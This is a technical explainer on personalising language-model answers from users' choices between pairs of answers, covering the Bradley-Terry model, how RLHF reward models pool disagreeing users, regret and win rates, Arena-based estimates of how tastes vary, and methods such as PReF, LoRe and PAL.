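# Personalising a language model's answers from a user's choices between pairs

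## What a choice between two answers tells a system

The large language model behind a chatbot can answer one question in many acceptable ways, such as briefly or at length, in plain prose or in tables, and with or without a worked example. People differ in which answers they like, and one way to handle this is to personalise from pairwise choices. The system shows a user two candidate answers to the same question and records which one they pick. After enough picks, it can estimate their tastes and choose an answer for them. The statistical model behind this dates from 1952, but most of the work on fitting it to individual chatbot users dates from 2025 and 2026.

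A user named Nora usually wants short answers. She asks how a heat pump works. The system writes her a two-sentence answer and a six-paragraph one, and she picks the short one. The system adjusts its estimate of her preferred length slightly towards shorter answers. It repeats this for her next few questions, and eventually shows her just one short answer.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, simulated this loop with 200 artificial users whose tastes stayed fixed. For each question, the system showed one answer from the model it currently rated best for the user and one from another model chosen at random, then used the user's pick to update its estimate by Bayes' rule. They compared the system's chosen answer with one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user. Users preferred the system's answer 53% of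 the time before any picks and 60% after 40 picks, a modest gain.

Nora could just write "keep it short", and for a taste as plain as hers that may work fine. The case for using choices is that some people can't do this. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, point out that users may be unaware of their own preferences, and that the average user struggles to write good instructions for a model. Comparing is also easier than scoring. Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, give the example of taste tests, where people can reliably say that A tastes better than B but have trouble scoring either one.

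### Three policies for asking

Systems differ mainly in how long they keep asking the user to choose. Under the policy "always ask", the system gives two answers to every question and the user picks one. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, study a tutor of this kind. A simulated student asks 24 questions, and for each one the system shows answers in two of six teaching styles. Nora would have to read two answers every time, which is extra work, but on the odd day when she wants the full six paragraphs, one of the answers may already have them.

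In the "ask for a while, then serve" approach, the system stops showing a second answer once it has a usable estimate of the user's preferences. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, ask each new user to make 10 to 20 comparisons, then generate single answers to suit that user. The user has less to read, but on the unusual day when Nora wants a longer answer, she still gets a short one unless something in her question shows what she wants.

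The remaining policy is to ask only when unsure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) gives a rule for computing how uncertain the outcome of a comparison is and requesting a human pick only when the uncertainty is high enough. The paper applies this rule to labelling training data, but it carries over to one user. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) gives theoretical limits for the same idea, covering both the mistakes an algorithm makes and the number of questions it asks.

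### Utility and the Bradley-Terry model

To learn from picks, a system needs some account of how tastes produce them. The usual account gives each answer a utility for each user, meaning a number for how much that user values that answer. The Bradley-Terry model then turns two utilities into the chance of a pick:

P(user picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(utility of A − utility of B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the utilities. The unit of utility in this model is the logit.

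| Lead of A over B | Odds of picking A | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 logits | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 1 logit | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 logits | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |

Suppose a short answer is worth 2 logits to Nora, a medium one 1.5 and a long one 0. She picks short over long 88% of the time, but short over medium only 62% of the time. When she picks the long answer over the short one, she may have been distracted, the long answer may have had a good example in it, or she may have wanted detail that day. Fradkin and colleagues write utility as a systematic part plus a random shock, which represents all such influences that the system can't observe. If the shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution (the type-I extreme value distribution), the logistic formula follows exactly.

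The formula uses only the differences between answers' utilities, so those differences are all a system can learn from a user's choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that adding 5 to the utility of every answer leaves each probability unchanged. A system therefore can't tell from Nora's choice of the short answer whether she thought it was good. Arena, the public website whose votes Fradkin and colleagues used, addresses this with a button for rejecting both answers, which accounted for 15% of the votes in their sample. The utilities of two answers can also be compared only if the dataset links them, either directly or through comparisons with other answers. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code, and so can't show that a poem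 has more utility than a program. This doesn't matter when choosing among answers to a single question.

The scale of utility is arbitrary too. Puech and colleagues multiply the gap in utility between the two answers by a noise parameter, β, before applying the logistic function. Doubling every utility and halving β therefore leaves the predicted picks unchanged, so a system can't tell from the picks whether a user has mild tastes and chooses carefully or has strong tastes and chooses carelessly. Setting β to 1 fixes the scale by convention, which allows utility to be measured in logits.

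### Why one pick is weak evidence

Users usually have only a slight preference between two real answers. Fradkin and colleagues estimate from the Arena votes that a user with average tastes picks an answer scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy over an otherwise identical answer scored 3 only 73% of the time. So even a large difference in accuracy shifts the choice by about 1 logit, and the user would pick the less accurate answer in more than a quarter of such pairs.

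Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 9% of users prefer shorter answers, other things equal. In a simplified model, everyone favours either short or long answers by 1 logit, and 9% favour short ones. A user who favours short answers is 2.7 times as likely to pick one as a user who favours long answers, so if a new user, Nora, picks a short answer, the odds that she favours them rise from 9:91 to about 24:91, a probability of 21%. The system should still predict that she favours long answers. It needs five more short picks than long ones to reach 94%. If Nora does favour short answers, she still picks the long one 27% of the time, so reaching that margin takes about eleven pairs on average.

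The calculation requires eleven pairs to identify one taste when both possible tastes are known in advance. Ryan and colleagues report that a user often supplies only 5 to 15 pairs in total. They also raise a problem that the calculation leaves out, which they call preference attribution. Two real answers differ in many ways, and a choice alone doesn't show whether the content or the presentation decided it. Nora may have picked the short answer because the long one contained an error.

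The same user can also want different styles in different contexts, as Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*. The answer she picks while skimming on a train is weak evidence of what she wants at her desk.

### What ordinary training does with disagreement

Developers already collect pairwise choices on a large scale, for a different purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of making a language model helpful, hired annotators compare pairs of answers. The developers fit a reward model, a trained model that predicts an answer's utility, and then adjust the language model to produce answers with high predicted utility. Fitting the reward model means finding the function r that maximises

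sum over all picks of log σ(r(question, picked answer) − r(question, rejected answer))

where σ is the logistic function. Nothing in this expression says who made the pick. Liu and colleagues spell out the assumption: all annotators share one preference mechanism. When annotators disagree, the procedure supposes that, in the words of *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), "aggregation recovers the true signal". For a question of fact that is often reasonable. For answer length it isn't.

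Tom's preferences are the reverse of Nora's. For him, a long answer is worth 2 logits, a medium one 1.5 and a short one 0. When choosing between short and long, Nora picks short 88% of the time and Tom 12%. If equal numbers of their choices are pooled, short wins half the comparisons, so the reward model gives both answers the same utility even though Nora and Tom each have a strong preference. When the medium answer is added, it beats the short one in 38% of Nora's comparisons and 82% of Tom's, which averages to 60%. By symmetry, it beats the long one equally often. The pooled model therefore ranks medium first, although Nora prefers short and Tom prefers long. Medium is a decent compromise if everyone must get the same answer, but a system that can tell Nora from Tom can give each of them the length they prefer.

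Pooling can also produce a worse compromise than this. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) describe three equally common types of reader of summaries. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third slightly prefers medium, valuing it at 1 and the others at 0. Averaged over readers, short and long are each worth 1.33 and medium only 1, but pooled training puts medium first because it beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons. Picks are a poor measure of how strong a preference is. An answer with a lead of 3 logits is picked 95 times in 100, hardly more than the 88 times for a lead of 2.

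A minority affects the fitted model differently from one of two evenly matched groups. In the simplified population above, 9% favour short answers by 1 logit and 91% favour long ones by 1 logit, so long answers win 69% of pooled comparisons. Nora and the others who favour short answers reduce the long answer's fitted lead by only 0.2 logits, from 1 to 0.8, and the model still prefers the long answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes the general effect, in which disagreement shrinks the margin between two answers and is not recorded separately in the reward model.

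*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) compared one pooled reward model with separate models for three inferred groups in a small test. It used 60 simulated raters in three groups, who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. As expected, the separate models did better, agreeing with 67.9% of choices against 46.9% for the pooled model. The size of the gap is less informative, because the pooled model did worse than guessing and had 768 inputs but fewer than 971 comparisons to learn from.

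The alternative is to let utility depend on the user as well as on the question and the answer. For instance, a system can use a taste vector, which is a list of numbers for how much one user values each feature of an answer. A single standard is still preferable in some areas, and Shirali and colleagues give truth and safety as examples.

### Win rate and regret

Policies can be compared by win rate, which is how often users prefer a policy's answer to that of a stated baseline. Fradkin and colleagues compute it by averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over users and questions, counting identical answers as half a win. Converting the average lead into a probability can give a different result. If a policy leads by 2 logits on half of all questions and ties on the rest, its average lead is 1 logit, which converts to 73%, but its win rate is the average of 88% and 50%, or 69%. Shenfeld and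 colleagues report a 67% win rate with real users, but their baseline is GPT-4o's default answers, so that figure can't be compared with the 60% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Regret measures the utility lost by showing or serving something other than the user's best available answer. If the system serves Nora a medium answer, the regret is 0.5 logits. With two answers on the screen there is more than one way to count. Strong regret adds up the shortfalls of both:

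strong regret = (best utility − utility of A) + (best utility − utility of B)

Showing Nora the short and long answers gives a regret of 0 + 2 = 2 logits, and showing her the short and medium answers gives 0.5. The regret can't go below 0.5 while the two answers have to differ, so "always ask" can't reach zero regret, but "serve one answer" can. Puech and colleagues subtract this minimum before they compare methods. Weak regret counts only the better of the two answers, so it is zero for both pairs.

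Whether weak or strong regret is the fairer measure depends on how the second answer affects the user. Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, recommend weak regret for applications such as food delivery, where a customer loses nothing as long as their favourite restaurant is on the list. They keep strong regret for search engines that mix the results of two ranking methods on one page, where a poor second method makes the page worse. A chatbot that shows two full answers falls somewhere between, because Nora can ignore the long answer but has to read some of it before deciding to.

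The choice of regret measure also affects how asking compares with serving. On the day when Nora's tastes flip and she wants the long answer, serving the short one gives a regret of 2 logits. Showing both gives a weak regret of zero, because the answer she wants is on the screen. The strong regret of showing both is 2 logits on any day, even when the pair includes an answer the system couldn't have foreseen she would want.

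Puech and colleagues' results complicate the case against pooling, because they show that it can work better than learning each student from scratch when there are only 24 picks per person. They tested both approaches on simulated students and scored them by strong regret. On two sets of students built by recombining a few shared traits, RUCB, a method that merges every student's picks into one table, removed 32% and 34% of the avoidable regret of showing random pairs, while learning from scratch removed 27% and 28%. When the students had eight new hand-written profiles, RUCB removed only 17%, and learning from scratch removed 30%.

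## Checking whether users differ enough to make personalising worthwhile

Puech and colleagues gave their simulated students different tastes. Real users may be more alike, and if nearly everyone likes the same answers, a system gains little from learning each person's tastes. A developer can check this before building anything by fitting a choice model to past votes, estimating how widely tastes vary, and calculating how much users would gain if the system had their tastes exactly right. The real gain will be smaller, because a system that infers tastes from picks will make mistakes, so if the calculated gain is low, there is no point in building the system.

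Fradkin and colleagues ran this check on 128,317 Arena votes covering 105 models. All the votes were on English prompts, and they date from June to August 2024 and April to July 2025. For each vote, a user wrote a prompt and compared answers from two models, which Arena picked at random and did not name until after the vote.

### A choice model in which tastes vary

The model splits a user's utility for an answer into four parts:

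utility = style + model − (accuracy weight × accuracy loss) + random shock

Style is a weighted sum of thirteen features: length, reading ease, the numbers of ordered lists, unordered lists, headers and bold phrases, the presence of a table, an emoji or a link, positive or negative tone, and assertive or tentative wording. The model part includes a fixed effect for each model, which captures whatever users in general like about it beyond accuracy and style. The model part also allows for differences in how much users like models with high benchmark scores, long context windows (the amount of text a model can take in) or step-by-step reasoning.

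A language model, GLM 5.2, graded the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. Compared with a perfect answer, an answer's value to the average user falls by 0.13 logits at a score of 9, 0.29 at 7, 1.3 at 3 and 2.9 at 1, so serious errors reduce its value far more than small ones. The grades are imperfect. When Claude Opus 4.8 regraded a sample, the two models agreed on an answer's band (low, middle or high) 81% of the time.

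The weight on each style feature is the sum of an average weight, a shift that depends on the prompt, and the user's own deviation. The shift is included because almost everyone wants more detail for some questions than for others. The deviation accounts for differences between users on the same question. Fradkin and colleagues assume that deviations follow a normal distribution and estimate its standard deviation for each feature. A standard deviation of zero would mean that all users give that feature the same weight on the same question.

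Votes from anonymous users can reveal a spread of tastes even when each vote is treated separately, because mixed tastes produce voting patterns that no single set of tastes can. Suppose half of users like tables by 2 logits and half dislike them by 2 logits. When two answers differ only in that one has a table, these tastes cancel out, as Nora's and Tom's did for length. The split shows up when one answer is already better for another reason. If everyone agrees that it is 2 logits better, it wins 88% of the time. Adding a table to it changes nothing if nobody cares about tables. If users are split, the half who like tables now pick it 98% of the time and the other half only 50%, so it wins 74% overall. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, fitted a similar model to the same two Arena releases and relies on the same principle.

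The inference depends on assumptions about how tastes are distributed. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, make no assumption about how one user's tastes relate to another's. In that case, even one vote each from unlimited users may not be enough to determine which model has the higher average utility, because votes are a poor measure of how strong a preference is, as with the three types of reader of summaries. Having the same user compare the same two models on the same task several times solves this. The number of repeats needed grows slowly, with the logarithm of 1 divided by the smallest gap between models. Arena can't supply many repeats, because its January 2024 dataset had fewer than three votes per user across all tasks. The inference therefore has to rely partly on the assumption that tastes are normally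 distributed, in place of the information that repeated votes would provide.

Fradkin and colleagues tested the estimation method on 100 simulated sets of 80,000 votes from users with known tastes. On average, it recovered standard deviations above 0.25 to within 5%, but it was unreliable for those below 0.15. These results support the method where its assumptions hold, but don't test whether they hold for Arena's users.

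### How far tastes spread

A wide spread of tastes is not enough to make personalising worthwhile. Users also have to disagree about which answer is better. Let d be the utility a user gets from adding some feature, such as a table. A system that treats everyone alike adds the feature if the average d is positive. A system that has each user's d adds it only for those who like it. So

value of knowing the taste = average of max(d, 0) − max(average of d, 0)

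The table applies this to four of the estimated tastes. The last column and the share for links are calculated from the estimated means and standard deviations.

| Feature added | Average weight (logits) | Standard deviation across users | Users who prefer the answer without it | Value of knowing the taste (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% | 0.24 |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% | 0.35 |
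| Link | −0.06 | 1.5 | 52% | 0.57 |
| One standard deviation of extra length | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% | 0.01 |

Learning who dislikes extra length is worth almost nothing on average, because the longer answer suits 91% of users and most of the rest dislike it only slightly. A user like Nora, who strongly prefers short answers, would be rare. Users disagree more about tables and emoji, where a rule that suits the average user goes against the wishes of more than 40% of people. But only 4% of the answers in the sample contain a link, 6% a table and 11% emoji, so a system won't often have to choose between answers that differ in these features unless it generates such answers itself.

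Caoui offers a useful comparison by treating all of a user's votes as coming from one set of tastes, whereas Fradkin and colleagues treat every vote as separate. Caoui's estimates imply that 40% of users prefer no table and 47% prefer no emoji, close to the figures above. But they also imply that 26% prefer shorter answers, rather than 9%, which raises the value of knowing a user's taste for length from 0.01 to 0.18 logits. The two models measure length differently, and Caoui has no accuracy grade for each answer, so length partly stands in for completeness in Caoui's model. I would not conclude from either model whether a user's taste for length is worth learning.

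The estimates for accuracy are less certain than those for tables and emoji. In the main version of the model, judged accuracy makes no difference to 16% of users, while a user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. The 16% figure depends on the assumption that nobody prefers less accurate answers. Without that assumption, the model fits equally well, and 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers. A version with three types of user fits better still and gives 35% of users a weight near zero. Some of these users may care about accuracy but disagree with the grader. All three versions predict similar gains from personalising, so this uncertainty has little effect on whether it is worthwhile.

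### What perfect knowledge of the user would be worth

To estimate how much users would gain from having their tastes catered to, Fradkin and colleagues collected answers from ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3, to each of 4,916 Arena prompts. They then drew 1,000 simulated users from the estimated distribution of tastes and compared several routers, which are rules for deciding which model's answer a user receives. The baseline router always chooses Gemini 2.5 Pro.

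| What the router uses | Mean gain over baseline (logits) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt and all ten answers, scored by the average user's tastes | 0.25 | 54% |
| The user's tastes alone, with one model for every prompt | 0.24 | 55% |
| The prompt, all ten answers and the user's tastes | 0.81 | 65% |

The prompt router gains little because it serves Gemini's answer on 61% of prompts. When the router also uses the user's tastes, it serves an answer from a model other than Gemini 71% of the time, and users prefer that answer to Gemini's in 71% of those cases. If the ten answers are the candidate pool, 0.81 logits is also the average regret of always serving Gemini's answer.

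Choosing one model per user takes much less compute, since the system generates only one answer to each prompt. It does about as well as the prompt router, and the difference between 54% and 55% is too small to rank them. Under this rule, 53% of users get a model other than Gemini. That share would be only 27% if users differed just in their tastes for style, and 47% if they differed just in their tastes for the three model attributes. One of those attributes is the context window, which users can't see. Caoui notes that it rarely matters in Arena's mostly short conversations. It is probably a proxy for something else about the models that users notice but the thirteen features don't measure.

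The share of the 0.81-logit gain that comes from the user's tastes depends on what we count first. If we start with the prompt router, which gains 0.25, adding the user's tastes gains the other 0.56, or 69% of the total. If we start with one model per user, the tastes account for only about 30%, and seeing the prompt and the ten answers accounts for the rest. The two kinds of information are more useful together than separately. A user's taste for tables helps only if the system can tell which answer has one, and having ten answers to choose from helps more when the system has information about the user's tastes.

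### A good match or a lucky draw

Picking the best of ten answers helps even when the models are equally good, so the improvement doesn't show that the chosen model suits the user. In the same way, the highest of ten dice rolls averages 5.8, while a single roll averages 3.5. A model's answers to the same prompt also vary by chance. For the average user, the utility of these answers has a standard deviation of 0.56 logits, about as large as the 0.54 for how well a model suits a particular prompt.

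Fradkin and colleagues therefore generated nine more answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro to each prompt and let the routers choose among ten Gemini answers.

| Mean gain over one Gemini answer (logits) | Ten Gemini answers | One answer from each of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the average user's tastes | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Chosen by this user's tastes | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Added by using this user's tastes | 0.23 | 0.56 |

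A single model can therefore provide 0.55 of the 0.81 logits, or about two thirds. Of that 0.55, 0.23 comes from matching the choice to the user rather than from luck. For example, if the system generates ten answers with Gemini, it can pick one for Nora that is shorter than Gemini's usual answer.

When a system chooses answers to suit the average taste, ten models do slightly worse than ten tries with the best one. When it chooses by the user's own tastes, ten models win 55% of the time against ten Gemini answers. Part of that advantage may arise because answers from ten models vary more, rather than because particular models consistently suit particular users, and the control can't separate these explanations. With only two answers to choose from, adding a second model hardly matters, since the win rate against the baseline is 55% whether the answers come from one model or two.

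The ceiling also depends on what the models write by default. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. Some of the answers expressed opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. People's choices varied widely within every country, but the default English answers of 21 models clustered in one corner of that range and matched 41% of people's scores. Each person's score averages a limited number of choices, so chance explains some of the spread among people, but it doesn't explain why the models cluster.

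Drawing more answers from the same model doesn't fix this. On average, four draws included an answer with traditional values for only 15% of prompts. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers together that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Knowing a user's tastes could therefore be more valuable with a deliberately varied pool than the ten default answers suggest.

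### Whether individuals rank models differently

A more direct check is to rank the models separately for each user and compare each ranking with the overall one. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) did this for the 115 users, out of 13,383 in an earlier Arena dataset, who had voted at least 25 times. These users had written an average of 59 prompts each, and the data covered 20 models. The paper measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

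When language models were ranked by utilities from the Bradley-Terry model, individual users' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking, and the correlation was below 0.1 for 57% of users. The average was 0.43 with Elo, a rating system from chess that adjusts the language models' ratings after every vote. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that overall rankings are a poor guide for most users.

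There are too few votes to support so strong a conclusion. A typical user cast 59 votes across 20 models, so each model appears in about six of them. Suppose all users agreed perfectly and the models' true utilities had a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. Six votes measure a model's utility with a standard error of at least 0.8 logits, so individual rankings would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the shared one. The Elo figure of 0.43 is not far below that. The Bradley-Terry figure is much lower, but it comes from the same votes, so differences in taste can't explain the gap. Bradley-Terry estimates can also become extreme with so few votes, since a model that wins every comparison has no finite best-fitting utility.

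There is some evidence that users do differ. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted each user's ratings from the topics and writing style of their prompts. Compared with predicting the average ratings for everyone, this reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry. But they tested on only 18 users and chose the predictor's design by its performance on those same users, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be for new users.

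Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, face a similar difficulty with about 89,000 decisive Arena votes in 116 languages. They find that 72% of these votes cancel against an opposite vote on the same two models. The same share would cancel if every user preferred the better model by about 0.6 logits. The better model would then win 64 votes in 100, and the other model's 36 votes would cancel 36 of those, so 72 votes would cancel in total. The dataset doesn't identify voters, so, as Moondra and colleagues acknowledge, they can't separate differences between users from noise in one user's votes.

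They also find that a separate ranking for each language fits that language's votes much better than the overall ranking does. Some of this improvement is overfitting, because they fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes and tested them on the same votes. To the extent that language matters, a system can identify it from the prompt without asking the user. Language can't account for the spread of tastes that Fradkin and colleagues estimate, since their votes are all on English prompts.

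### Predicted gains from older models

No user has voted on the routers' choices. Fradkin and colleagues use the fitted choice model both to select answers and to score them, so its mistakes can count as gains. If the model overestimates how much Nora likes links, the router serves her an answer with a link and the evaluation records an improvement, even if the link is broken. On votes held back from the fitting, the predicted probabilities matched users' choices fairly well, with some overconfidence for the most lopsided pairs. This suggests the model is reliable for ordinary pairs of answers, but it is weaker evidence about answers that a router has picked out of ten because their predicted utility is unusually high.

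The simulated users also keep the same tastes from one prompt to the next. If some of the estimated spread comes from each person's tastes changing from day to day, a system that remembers those tastes will gain less than 0.81 logits.

The ten models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are much better. If the newer models' answers are nearly always accurate, style may decide more of users' choices, which would make personalising more valuable. If developers have settled on similar styles, the answers will differ less and personalising will be less valuable. Fradkin and colleagues present the method, rather than the exact gains, as their main contribution. A developer would need to repeat the calculation with current models and their own users' votes before relying on a figure like 65%.

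## Choosing how to represent a user's tastes

How a system represents a user's tastes determines how many choices it needs from them. The most flexible option is a separate reward model for every user. When Shenfeld and colleagues tried this with simulated users, a model trained on one user's choices needed more than 500 to reach full performance, whereas real users often supply 5 to 15.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes each answer with 4,096 numbers taken from an existing reward model. A separate linear model for Nora would need 4,096 weights. After she has made four picks, countless sets of weights would predict all four correctly but give different predictions for the fifth. Each pick carries at most one bit of information, so ten picks can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of user, and fewer if some picks are careless.

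Every practical method therefore uses existing data or an existing language model to identify which differences between answers people tend to care about, and infers only a few numbers or a short text for each new user.

### Weights on named features

The simplest option is a taste vector over features that the developer chooses:

utility = (length weight × length) + (table weight × table) + …

For each user, the system can fit one weight per feature, such as an answer's length or whether it contains a table. A program can measure these features, so this option needs no training before the first user arrives. Past votes still help because they supply average weights to start from, as in the Arena model of Fradkin and colleagues. The user can read their own weights and correct them.

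A system that uses a list of named features can't learn a taste for anything missing from the list. If Nora likes answers that open with an example, and no feature records examples, the system may wrongly attribute her choices to length. A single weight on length can only favour the shortest or the longest answer, so a taste for medium answers needs another feature, such as the distance from 200 words. The weights also stay the same for every question unless the developer adds combinations such as "length, when the question is about code", and each combination adds a weight to estimate. Named features suit a system whose answers differ in a few known ways and which has little data from other users.

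### Learning the features from many users

Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, replaces the list with base reward functions. A neural network learns these from many users' picks. Each function takes a question and an answer and returns a score, and a user's utility is a weighted sum of the scores:

utility for user i = λ₁ φ₁(question, answer) + … + λ_J φ_J(question, answer)

The functions φ are the same for everyone, and the weights λ are the user's taste vector. J, the number of functions, was six or eight in the main experiments.

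Two base functions are enough to represent both Nora, who values short, medium and long answers at 2, 1.5 and 0 logits, and Tom, whose values are the reverse:

| Base function | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ (brevity) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| φ₂ (avoiding extremes) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nora's taste vector is (1, 0.5) and Tom's is (−1, 0.5). Nora's utilities are now 1, 0.5 and −1. Each is 1 lower than before, but the gaps between them are the same.

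PReF finds the functions from users' picks, which can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. A cell holds 1 if the user picked the first answer and 0 if they picked the second. If each cell instead held the exact probability of the user picking the first answer, the inverse of the logistic function would turn it into a utility gap. The resulting table would be the product of two smaller ones, containing the users' taste vectors and the pairs' score gaps, and splitting it would be a standard problem. In practice, most cells are empty and the rest hold single picks.

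Fitting both smaller tables at once is unstable, because the best scores depend on the weights and the best weights depend on the scores. Training can get stuck on a poor solution. PReF therefore works in three steps:

1. It applies singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of approximating a large table with a few patterns, to the table of picks. This gives a rough taste vector for each user and rough score gaps for each pair.
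2. It trains the network to produce those score gaps from the text, so that it can also score answers nobody has judged.
3. It adjusts the network and the taste vectors together to make the observed picks as likely as possible under the Bradley-Terry model, with a penalty on the squared size of the taste vectors (L2 regularisation).

When Shenfeld and colleagues left out either the SVD start or the penalty, the results varied more between training runs. Leaving out the SVD start did the most harm to predictions for new users.

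The penalty is there because the solution isn't unique. Doubling every score and halving every weight changes no prediction. More generally, if Λ holds the taste vectors, Φ holds the score gaps and R is any invertible matrix, then

ΛᵀΦ = (ΛᵀR⁻¹)(RΦ)

so the picks fit both versions equally well. For example, one base function could be Nora's utility and the other Tom's. Their taste vectors would then be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the same predictions as before. The penalty discourages very large weights, but it can't choose between versions that differ only by a rotation, because rotating a taste vector doesn't change its size.

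A single weight in PReF therefore has no fixed meaning. To interpret the functions, Shenfeld and colleagues found the directions in which answers' scores varied most and asked GPT-4 to describe the answers at both ends of each one. GPT-4's labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to traits the researchers had built into the data.

For a new user, the system keeps the base functions fixed and fits only the J weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has none of the instability of the first stage.

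LoRe uses the same formula but requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. Nora can have weights of (1, 0) and Tom (0, 1), and someone with (0.5, 0.5) likes medium answers best. Tom can't have a weight of −1 on brevity, so LoRe needs a separate function that rewards length. LoRe also has much less to train, just one linear layer on top of the 4,096 numbers.

LoRe has a practical advantage over PReF because it can learn from datasets in which no two users judged the same pair. PReF starts with an SVD, which needs several users to judge the same pair, and few datasets have this overlap. PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, has none, so Shenfeld and colleagues added choices by 50 simulated participants for each pair. Bose and colleagues trained LoRe on PRISM's real choices, with fewer than four pairs per user on average.

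Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, keep the weighted sum and train the weights from which every new user starts. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, splits each training user's picks into two groups. It moves the starting weights w₀ a few steps towards the first group:

user's weights = w₀ − step size × gradient of the prediction error on the first group

It then tests the adjusted weights on the second group, and changes w₀ and the base functions to improve those predictions. This produces a starting point, not necessarily the average taste, from which a few steps help as much as possible. This suits a service where each new user makes only a few picks.

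Meta Reward Modeling also gives extra weight in training to users whose picks it predicts badly. That should help people with unusual tastes, such as Nora. But careless picks are also hard to predict, so the method may fit the noise in them.

### How PReF performed

Shenfeld and colleagues built a dataset of 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as liking concise and formal answers. GPT-4o made each user's choices between pairs of answers. The researchers compared PReF with two earlier methods, VPL and PAL, after 5, 10 and 20 choices from each new user.

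| Method | 5 picks | 10 picks | 20 picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The paper's text describes these percentages as AUC-ROC, which measures how well a reward model separates the pairs where a user picked the first answer from those where they picked the second. The table's caption instead describes them as win rates over the original model's answers. On either measure, 50% means the method achieved nothing, and the order of the methods is the same. PReF and VPL are level after five picks, and only PReF keeps improving after ten. The test may favour PReF somewhat, because a weighted sum is well suited to describing users built from two separate traits.

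With 40 picks per user on the extended PRISM data, adding base functions beyond the sixth brought little improvement. The SVD of the training picks also showed a bend at about six patterns, which suggests a way to choose J with little computation. GPT-4o made these picks from written profiles and may portray people as simpler than they are, so the results don't show that human taste has six dimensions.

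PReF also did better than users' own instructions. PRISM's participants had each described in writing how they wanted a model to behave. Answers that followed these descriptions beat answers without personalisation 62% of the time, while PReF's answers did so 77% of the time after five picks and 80% after ten. A language model again simulated the users, so this is weak evidence that real people would gain more from making five picks than from writing a few sentences.

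The study with real people had 28 volunteers, mostly from technical fields, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF learned each volunteer's tastes from the first 15 picks and was tested on the other 15, but the volunteers didn't know about the split. Each test pair contained a one-paragraph answer from GPT-4o and a revision of it, which PReF chose from a large pool of revisions in different styles. Volunteers preferred the revision 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

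That interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent comparisons would give, which suggests that the benefit varied a lot between people. In Shenfeld and colleagues' breakdown, some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. The base functions came from the simulated users, so they covered only a small set of traits, and some volunteers may have cared about something else.

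The study doesn't separate the benefit of personalising from the benefit of revising. Volunteers may have preferred many of the revisions to the original, whoever they were for. Including a third answer, chosen by PReF from the same pool for the average user, would have separated the two benefits.

### Ideal points built from prototypes

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, represent a user by the answer they would like best. A network f places each answer at a point in a space, the user has an ideal point in the same space, and utility falls with the squared distance between them. Suppose short, medium and long answers sit on a line at 1, 0 and −1, and

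utility = −½ × (answer's position − ideal point)²

If Nora's ideal point is 1, her utilities are 0, −0.5 and −2, with the same gaps as before. Tom's ideal point is −1, and someone whose ideal point is 0 likes medium answers best.

Multiplying out the square shows how this relates to base functions. With the ideal point written as a, Nora's utility gap between answers A and B is

a × (position of A − position of B) − ½ × (position of A² − position of B²)

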